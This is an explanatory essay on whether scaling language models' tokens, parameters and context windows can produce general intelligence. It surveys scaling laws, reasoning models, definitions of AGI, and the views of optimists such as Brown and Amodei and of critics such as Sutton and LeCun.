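# Can scaling language models with more tokens and longer context reach general intelligence?

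## What is being scaled and what counts as general intelligence

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, and by repeating this step it can hold a conversation, write software or prove a theorem. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They have improved over the past several years partly because the models have more internal numbers, train on more text and can work with more text at once. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, and researchers disagree about whether scaling models in these ways will produce it.

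Some people hold that language models keep getting more accurate as they are given more text to process and longer contexts, and that this will eventually produce AGI. Others think it won't. But "scaling" and "general intelligence" each have several meanings, and people on both sides switch between them without noticing.

### How a language model produces text

The program first splits its input into tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A common method starts from single characters and keeps merging the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen length. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a related method splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but keeps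 "beautiful" whole.

Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that includes information about the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and one trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small neural network then reworks each vector separately. After the final layer, the program converts the last token's vector into a probability that each token on its list comes next. The numbers inside the network that determine what these steps do are its parameters. Training adjusts them, and their count, which now runs from millions to over a trillion, is the usual measure of a model's size.

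Attention is where context comes in. For each token a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the dimension of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "the swimmer sat on the river bank", the vector for "bank" can draw on "river" and "swimmer" to represent the land beside a river rather than a financial institution. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once.

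Each forward pass produces one next token. The program picks it according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The same loop produces a two-word greeting or a forty-page proof. The program stores the keys and values of past tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store grows in proportion to the length of the text, and van Duijn and colleagues note that with long contexts it quickly takes up most of the memory.

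In the standard design, the number of layers is fixed, and a forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, plus the operations needed for attention. The network therefore does about as much arithmetic for a comma as for the answer to an equation. Such a model can put more computation into a hard problem only by generating more tokens, which then become part of its input.

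### Four things that can grow

"Scaling" can refer to any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Who sets it, and when | What raising it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer, before training | More arithmetic and memory for every token, in training and in use |
| Training tokens (the text a model learns from, counted in tokens) | The developer, for the training run | A longer training run, and more text to fill it |
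| Token budget (all the tokens a model may read and write on one task) | The developer or user, for each task | Time and money on that task |
| Context window | The developer, through the model's design and training | Memory, and more attention work per token |

The most common confusion is over the phrase "more tokens", which can mean either that a model is trained on more text or that it reads and writes more text while it works. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other. For example, van Duijn and colleagues warn that developers are rapidly running out of good human writing on the internet. That is a serious objection to a plan that relies on ever more human text for training, but not to letting a model use more tokens on each task, since the model writes much of that text itself. The shortage is one reason developers turned to using more computation on each task.

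The token budget also differs from the context window on long tasks, though people treat them as one thing. A model can go past its window if the surrounding software replaces earlier material with a summary, a technique called compaction. The budget can then be many times the window. However, the model loses access to anything the summary omits unless it has been stored outside the context.

Even "a bigger model" has become ambiguous. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. The total count indicates how much the model can store, and the active count indicates how much arithmetic it does per token. A claim about the effect of adding parameters has to specify which count has grown.

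### The training law

For two of the four quantities there is a well-known formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a model that always put probability 1 on the right token would have a loss of 0. They then fitted this curve:

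L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can know for sure what follows "my favourite colour is". A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, because a network of limited size falls short of the ideal even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for having learned from only D tokens, in a limited number of training steps. Both penalties shrink slowly towards zero as N and D grow; doubling N, for example, cuts the parameter penalty by about a fifth. Increasing either N or D does not reduce the other's penalty.

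The formula helps developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text, since training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computing power as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Scaling up was sound advice, but most developers had been increasing model size when they should have put more of their computing power into training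 on more text.

The formula in the 2022 law does not include the token budget or the context window, which the derivation treats as a fixed maximum. The law therefore does not show that longer reasoning or longer contexts will keep helping.

The law predicts next-token loss, not ability. There is reason to expect ability to improve as loss falls. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text is a record of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a program that predicts it better also models the products of that thinking better. But loss is an average over all tokens, so the token that determines whether a proof is correct counts no more than the comma after it.

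A model's answers can even get worse as its loss falls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a task in which a model must say whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt first shows several bets where the sensible choice also happened to win, then one where it lost. Larger models did worse than random guessing, presumably because they had picked up the misleading pattern in the examples more firmly. Tasks like this are exceptions, but they show that a lower loss does not guarantee a better answer.

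Researchers long considered it unreliable to predict test scores directly, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a simple curve that works rather well. If Q is accuracy and C is the computation spent on training, −log Q falls as a power of C. They fitted the curve on smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times the computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, though by 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Their formula has no counterpart to E because the best possible accuracy is 1, so the unpredictability of text does not limit the accuracy a model can reach.

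This is a real advance, though over a modest range and on existing tests. A test score is still not the same as the ability the test is supposed to measure. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically shifted models' scores, which should not happen if the models can do arithmetic.

### How models learned to use a larger budget

Early chatbots mostly answered straight away, so a large token budget was of little use to them. Training on next-token prediction produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and tune it towards answers that people prefer. Reasoning models came from adding another stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

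Van Duijn and colleagues describe a version for mathematics and programming in which the model writes several attempts at the same problem. A checker, such as a unit test or a proof assistant, gives each attempt a reward of +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored better than the others in the group. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy, and recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one.

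Since the reward depends on the final answer, this training strengthens whatever intermediate text, made up of reasoning tokens, tends to come before right answers, such as trying cases, checking a step or starting again. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 were early models of this kind, and they made the token budget worth scaling. How much a larger budget helps depends on the task and on the method of searching and checking. Reinforcement learning also blurs the division in the table above, because it is a form of training, but the model learns largely from text it wrote itself.

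### Three definitions of general intelligence

The best-known definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, the strongest defence of the economic ones is that society would change if machines could do most jobs better than people, whatever one thinks about the nature of intelligence. The paper's main criticism is that economic value is not a property of a mind, so the definition mixes what a system can do with the economics of putting it to work. Definitions also differ in whom the machine has to match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires the level of a typical worker in most professions and another that requires the level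 of experts in each field. OpenAI has lately put less weight on the term AGI, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

A second approach defines AGI as matching people across a range of mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It draws on a leading psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and it scores ten of them, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

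Because this definition weights its components equally, a system with no lasting memory cannot score above 90%, even if its mathematics is superhuman. The two camps disagree about whether a very long context can substitute for that memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they do not measure economic value. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a similar but looser definition, the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that reaches this level to already be superhuman at many things, because current models' abilities are so uneven.

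The third definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Chollet treats skill as only the output of this process, because with unlimited experience a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises at all. He did not offer this as the one true definition, but unlike the economic definition, it takes into account how a model acquired its abilities. Trillions of training tokens therefore count against a model, since a person reaches comparable skill with a tiny fraction of that text.

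Some actual systems count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither specified a definition or a test.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns new skills by placing it in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so that it must work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps (62.7% with the standard software), and needed fewer actions than the median person. It passes this test of quick learning, but Chollet's definition would also count its training against it, which the score does not reflect.

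Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reviewed the public evidence just after the release and found no demonstration that Astra meets the economic definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A possible reason is that Astra is unreliable on long tasks. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra could work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, and few employers would accept even a 20% failure rate. The article also reports that Astra invents useful notation for a problem but loses it when the task ends, a weakness that the long-term memory storage category of the ten-ability battery is meant to expose.

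So "will scaling reach general intelligence?" has no single answer until one has settled what grows and what counts as arrival.

### The two views

Optimists believe that language models become more accurate on an ever wider range of tasks as their token budgets and context windows grow. They expect this trend to continue until models reach general intelligence, without the need for a fundamentally different kind of system.

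Sceptics argue that a language model draws on patterns it stored during training. In one version of this view, adding parameters only multiplies these patterns, or "branches", and ability collapses when the model has few tokens to work with. Sceptics conclude that larger token budgets and longer contexts help a model make better use of what it has already stored, but that general intelligence will need something else.

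## The case that more tokens and context will suffice

The optimists' case comes down to four premises:

1. General methods that use more computation end up beating methods built on human expertise.
2. The tokens a model spends on a task are like hours of work, so a failure may only mean that the budget ran out.
3. The stronger a model is, the longer extra tokens keep helping it, so nobody has yet measured the ceiling.
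4. A long enough context could replace learning on the job.

If all four are true, developers can fix a model's failure at a task by spending more on computing, whether for a larger token budget, a longer context or a stronger successor.

### Strong and moderate versions

The strong version of the claim is that today's design is good enough and needs only more tokens and longer context. In its purest form, the claim was that predicting the next token would suffice, given enough text. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 conversation, researcher Francois Chaubard attributes that view to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but adds that Sutskever doesn't necessarily believe it now.

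Chaubard was talking to Noam Brown, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning models and was sceptical of that view from early on. In a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled telling Sutskever in late 2021 that AGI was far off because language models had no general way to reason. He thought scaling up pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction, might produce superintelligence for "a quadrillion dollars", but the money would run out first. Brown expected that finding a general way to reason would take a long time, and admits he was wrong about that.

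Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to the strong version today. In February 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that the broad skills models gain from pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with what they pick up from their context while they work, "may just be enough". He means enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large number of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. He is 90% confident that this will happen within ten years, and has a hunch, at about even odds, that it will take one to three. He attributes the remaining 10% equally to disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He allows that the present recipe may leave gaps. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),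 Amodei thought AI was advancing so fast that developers should slow down.

In the moderate version, scale accounts for most of the progress, but developers also have to add training methods, tools, and loops in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Brown's view fits this version, since he regards reasoning as a new ingredient and his team at OpenAI also works on getting many models to cooperate. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he later described the laboratories' current bet that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skill, though he doubts that this will be enough.

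If models reach a milestone only after developers invent a new stage of training, that supports the moderate version but not the strong one. The strong version is also hard to define because "today's design" keeps changing. The training methods Amodei now treats as given include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which early chatbots lacked. Both men work for companies that sell tokens, which is a reason to judge their arguments rather than rely on their confidence.

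### General methods beat hand-built ones

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) saw the same pattern several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes their program. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

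Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it improve relative to those that can't. He says two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. Defenders of scaling regard pretraining as the learning and long reasoning as a kind of search. Brown ended *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, with Sutton's words.

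Amodei reached a similar view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques hardly matter, and that progress depends on raw computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at large scale, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining did. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. Patel complained that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, has no published scaling law.

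This premise supports the optimists only if computing power keeps growing and language models are general methods in Sutton's sense. The growth seems fairly sure to continue for a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate it at tenfold a year, rounding down the product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. But they think it just as possible that the current approach will hit its natural limits by the end of the decade.

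It is more doubtful that language models are the right kind of method. Sutton wrote that he wanted "agents that can discover like we can", not agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a language model starts with an enormous stock of those discoveries. On this reading, the training text is one more body of human knowledge that helps at first and gets in the way later. Sutton rejects the optimists' use of his essay, and in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

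Brown reasonably replies that learning everything from scratch could work in principle but would be impractical. The program AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone and did better than its predecessor, which had started from human games. From about 2017 to 2021, researchers tried to do without human data more generally. This didn't work well in the video game StarCraft, while pretraining on internet text gave results that Brown calls hard to argue with.

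This defends language models as a starting point, but Sutton's history also shows that a general method can win and later be replaced. Hidden Markov models, the statistical technique that won in speech recognition, later lost to deep learning. Language models could likewise beat every hand-built rival and then lose to another method. The premise makes it reasonable to bet on computation, but it doesn't show that language models will reach general intelligence.

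It is also a problem for the moderate version. Before reasoning models, developers wrote elaborate software that called a model many times to imitate reasoning. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning models made this software unnecessary and that in many ways it now makes results worse. He expects much of today's scaffolding, the software built around a model, to be "washed away by scale" too. If so, some of the tools and loops in the moderate version are temporary aids.

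### Tokens as hours of work

Brown's belief in thinking time comes from games. In 2015, his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands of poker. Their program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Until then, poker researchers had mostly competed to build bigger models. For the next match, Brown's group had the program think during play by working out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game a hand had reached. The new program, Libratus, won in 2017. Brown told Latent Space that in poker and two other games, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

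The Go program AlphaGo Zero provides a similar comparison. It has a neural network that can propose a move at once and a search procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations. The complete program is superhuman, but the network without search is much weaker. Liu writes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on the Stanford lecture, that search can turn a good predictor of moves into a far better decision maker.

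Reasoning tokens are supposed to do for language models what search did for these programs, since a model can compute more only by writing more. According to Brown's slides, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and models inside scaffolds now work for days or weeks. Giving a model only an hour is therefore not a fair test of whether it can do a job that takes a person a year.

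Brown says that in 2017 he was more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. But he told The Transcript Desk's listeners that existing models could probably do it with the right scaffold, and that the main obstacle is now the length of the task, since the text alone takes at least 100,000 tokens.

But search works unusually well in games, because the program can simulate moves exactly and the end of the game shows who won. Even Brown's poker methods depended on hidden information being limited. In two-player Texas hold 'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. The methods stop working in Stratego, where 40 hidden pieces can be arranged in close to 40 factorial ways. Brown therefore turned to reasoning that would work in general. He also warns against expecting language models to improve by playing against themselves, as Go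 programs did. Such practice converges on a strategy that won't lose on average in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but there is no such guarantee in mathematics or most other work.

So tokens are like working hours only if the model is failing because it has taken too few steps, and if it or something else can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Brown gives examples where thinking is useless. A model without web access either knows someone's date of birth or doesn't, and a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it.

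Chaubard raised a harder case with Brown. Bubble sort sorts a list slowly, by repeatedly swapping neighbours; merge sort, which sorts parts of the list and then combines them, is much faster on long lists. If nobody had invented merge sort and a model had seen only examples of bubble sort, it seems that no amount of thinking would lead it to merge sort. Brown agreed about a model trained so narrowly, and said this is why training data has to be diverse. He argued that a model with any chance of finding merge sort will eventually find it, and that the discovery is easy to recognise because the list gets sorted so much faster. Chaubard objected that blind search would take far too long, and Brown accepted that the model needs a good sense of where to look.

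A little arithmetic shows how much this concedes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a trillion, the same odds take a trillion attempts. A larger token budget therefore helps only if training has already made the right idea fairly likely, and it can't replace a stronger model. These figures also assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

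Finding the right answer among many attempts also isn't enough without a way to identify it. One simple method is to take the most common answer, but this selects a mistake if the model usually makes the same one. According to Brown's slides, the method stops helping before 100 attempts. A longer chain of reasoning can help a model correct itself, as Liu points out, but it can also lead the model to rationalise a wrong answer. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, what technical problem might hold AI back over the next decade. Schulman mentioned that models may not check their own work well enough.

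### The unmeasured ceiling

The pigeon also illustrates the next step in the argument, that a more capable thinker gains more from thinking time. Brown believes that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. The example in his conversation with Chaubard is GPT-3, where stringing a thousand queries together would hardly have produced anything cleverer than GPT-3 itself. Doing the same with current models can make a large difference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown generalizes that the more capable models become, the more their performance depends on the computation they get to use.

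A benchmark score is then one point on a curve, often near the cheap end. According to Brown's Stanford slides, tests of whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm typically cost under $100 to run, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million. The results of such tests don't show what the model could do with the larger budget.

For the optimists to be right, the point at which extra tokens stop helping must keep moving as models improve, far enough to reach work that takes people months or years. It isn't enough for that point to be further out than people thought. The argument doesn't guarantee that it will keep moving, so researchers will have to measure how performance changes with more tokens as models improve.

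The view also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a model fails with a million tokens, an optimist can ask for ten million, and then for a hundred million. Nobody has found a ceiling, but there could be one just beyond the largest budget tried. Brown proposes that developers publish each model's performance against computation and project the curve to larger budgets. This partly meets the objection, because the projections can turn out wrong. If successive models stopped improving at the same budget, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

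This remedy works less well for very long tasks. Brown acknowledges in his slides that the only way to know for sure what a system will do after a month is to run it for a month. He told Latent Space that this delay may be the strongest reason to expect slow progress, since researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Running many attempts in parallel saves time but uses computation less efficiently.

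Cost is the other limit. Brown answers that prices fall quickly, and he suggests in his slides that something costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a ten-thousandfold drop. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. At the faster rate, going from $1 million to $100 would take about three and a half years. Expensive abilities therefore tend to become cheap, but usually more slowly than in Brown's example.

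### Context in place of experience

A language model normally doesn't get better at a job over months as an employee does, because its parameters stay fixed after training. In 2025, Brown described current models as "geniuses, but it's their first day on the job", because they spend another ten minutes working out a task similar to the last one. He thought developers still had to build the missing ability, which researchers call continual learning. Some optimists believe a long enough context could provide it.

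Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much context a model might need to hold months of work experience. If a model records its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, a million tokens last about half an hour and ten million about six hours. Ten billion last about eight months of continuous recording, which is more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that everything a person reads and thinks at work comes to around 100,000 tokens a day, so about 40 million tokens might hold many months of experience.

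Amodei finds some support for the idea in programming, where a new engineer may need six months to learn a large codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. He told Patel that learning from context resembles human learning on the job, though it is somewhat weaker and shorter-term, and he thinks a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He uses the same comparison to answer the objection that models need trillions of words and people don't. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and a person's own learning, and thinks it is fairer to compare on-the-job learning with what a trained model does with its context.

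For context to replace experience, windows have to become much longer, models have to use their contents well, and the experience has to exist in a form that a model can read. Amodei calls the length "an engineering and inference problem". Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to store the keys and values. Epoch AI reports that context windows have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from one million tokens to ten billion in under three years. Patel, however, says that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range. Google DeepMind had a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro but withheld it because of the cost.

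Models also often lose track of the text well before the context window is full. Amodei suggests that this happens when developers train models on short contexts and then offer long ones. If so, training on longer contexts should fix it, and tests of long-context performance can check whether it does.

Patel's deeper objection is that code is a special case, because programmers write down most of what a newcomer needs to know. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and much of what they learn is never written down. Epoch AI accepts that a text summary loses some of this tacit knowledge. It replies that a much larger window would need less summarising, that a model could use idle time to work through its recent experience, and that it could store the result as keys and values instead of prose. Amodei answers that a future system could watch Patel's old interviews,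 study the history of edits and ask him and his staff questions. These plans are plausible, but they rely on extra methods, so they support the moderate version more than the strong one.

Patel also asks why, if models learn so well from context, companies pay for training environments that teach them to use Excel or Slack. Amodei compares this to the early days of pretraining, when models generalised well only once they were trained on a broad sample of the internet rather than a narrow range of text. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way if it covers a broad enough range of tasks. Slack would then be one of many examples from which a model learns something general. Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, agrees, but when Patel asked him how the programme might still fail, he said that this generalisation might never fully arrive and continual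 learning might stay unsolved.

Besides longer context, Anthropic is working on other forms of continual learning, and Amodei sees a good chance of a solution within a year or two. He believes models could generate trillions of dollars even without one. That might bring them close to the economic definition of AGI, but they still wouldn't meet a definition that requires lasting memory.

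## The case that language models are a dead end

The critics all doubt that more tokens and longer context will produce general intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. Richard Sutton says that language models don't learn from the consequences of acting. Yann LeCun says that text can't teach them how the physical world works. François Chollet distinguishes having skills from being able to acquire them. Ilya Sutskever thinks the field needs new ideas before more scale, and Gary Marcus points to errors that persist in models of every size. Some of their remedies contradict each other, so evidence against one critic often doesn't refute the others' arguments.

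### Learning from consequences

Sutton won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for helping to found reinforcement learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He argued that such a model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Animals, by contrast, learn by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting.

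Sutton argues that knowledge must be something the learner can check. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can test its beliefs as it acts. In conversation, he says, there is no right thing to say, only things that people are likely to say. A language model therefore gets no feedback during use on whether it did well, and it can't keep learning without that feedback.

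Patel objected that predicting the next token and updating on surprise is a kind of learning from results. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response. If a user answers unexpectedly, the model's parameters don't change. Patel then cited the model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that mathematics supplies a goal, but compared it to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned.

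That answer applies less widely than it did. Developers now use reinforcement learning not only for mathematics but also for programming and computer use, where the model often has to run something to find out what it does. The model therefore acts, sees the result and receives a reward, but only during training. The part of Sutton's objection that still holds is that the model stops learning when the developer releases it.

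Sutton thinks learning can't stop there because the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. Nobody can teach a system in advance about the particular clients and colleagues it will meet. In their conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed applied the same argument to synthetic training data, which Sutton called "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny next to the real one. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road, and that the system should be able to do this itself.

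Javed objects that giving a model more context changes its state but not its weights (its parameters). He does not object to pretraining itself. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Their brains revise something that had held true for 20 years. The optimists' fourth premise, that a long context could replace learning on the job, implies that a model could do something comparable by reading notes about its own past. Sutton and Javed deny this, and it is their clearest disagreement with the optimists.

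Sutton's alternative is an agent with four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that predicts how well things will turn out, a perception system that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action would lead to. To learn from distant rewards, it compares successive predictions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the predicted long-term reward before an action, V(s′) is the prediction after it, r is any immediate reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. In chess, r is zero until the game ends, but capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning and so reinforces the move immediately. Sutton says the same mechanism lets someone learn from progress towards a goal ten years away, such as building a company.

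The practical obstacle is that updating a network on one new example tends to damage what it has already learned. Sutton calls this problem curable. He would give each weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move, and would keep adding new units with random weights to preserve the network's capacity to learn. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing language model, but he thinks they could train a new foundation model with them from the start. If he is right, the dead end is the practice of freezing language models after training, more than the models themselves.

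In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That month he gave a talk on his proposed design, OaK, in which an agent sets its own subproblems, learns a skill for solving each one, and plans with those skills. He acknowledged that nobody can build it yet and said that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). So the critics' favoured alternative to scaling has no large-scale results to compare with those of language models.

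### A model of the physical world

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued again in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. He said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice.

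A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. A system that tries to predict each pixel will waste effort on details like the exact movement of leaves. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore compresses its observations into a more abstract description and predicts that instead. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of such rival approaches, describes a robot that used one version of JEPA to move unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to build systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose between them. LeCun also argues that small errors compound as a language model's output gets longer, but that claim is about long outputs, not about text as a source of knowledge.

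LeCun's comparison with the teenager doesn't establish that slow learning is a problem specific to language models. Waymo's driving system isn't a language model, and it has learned from more than 200 million miles on real roads, equal to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, plus billions of simulated miles. If it too needs vastly more practice than a person, then slow learning is a weakness of current machine learning in general, and replacing text with video and sensor data won't fix it by itself.

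The evidence is mixed on whether predicting text produces a model of the world. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model still developed an internal representation of the board, which it used to choose moves. In a later experiment, models trained on turn-by-turn driving directions for New York learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implicit in them was full of nonsensical routes. So a model can infer the structure behind a text, but predicting the text well doesn't guarantee that it has.

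Sutton also wants a world model, but a different kind. In his July talk, he called it extremely narrow to treat world models as low-level physics simulators, and said a proper one should answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy. This criticism applies more to systems that generate realistic video than to JEPA, which deliberately discards low-level detail. In an interview the same day as the talk, reported by 金 (2026) in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton counted LeCun's company among those betting on experience.

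The importance of LeCun's objection depends on the definition of general intelligence. The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues tests ten abilities, including visual processing, but it doesn't test driving or handling objects, so a system could score highly and still be unable to do kitchen work. Under the economic definition, the objection's importance depends on how much valuable work is physical.

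### Skill, learning and new ideas

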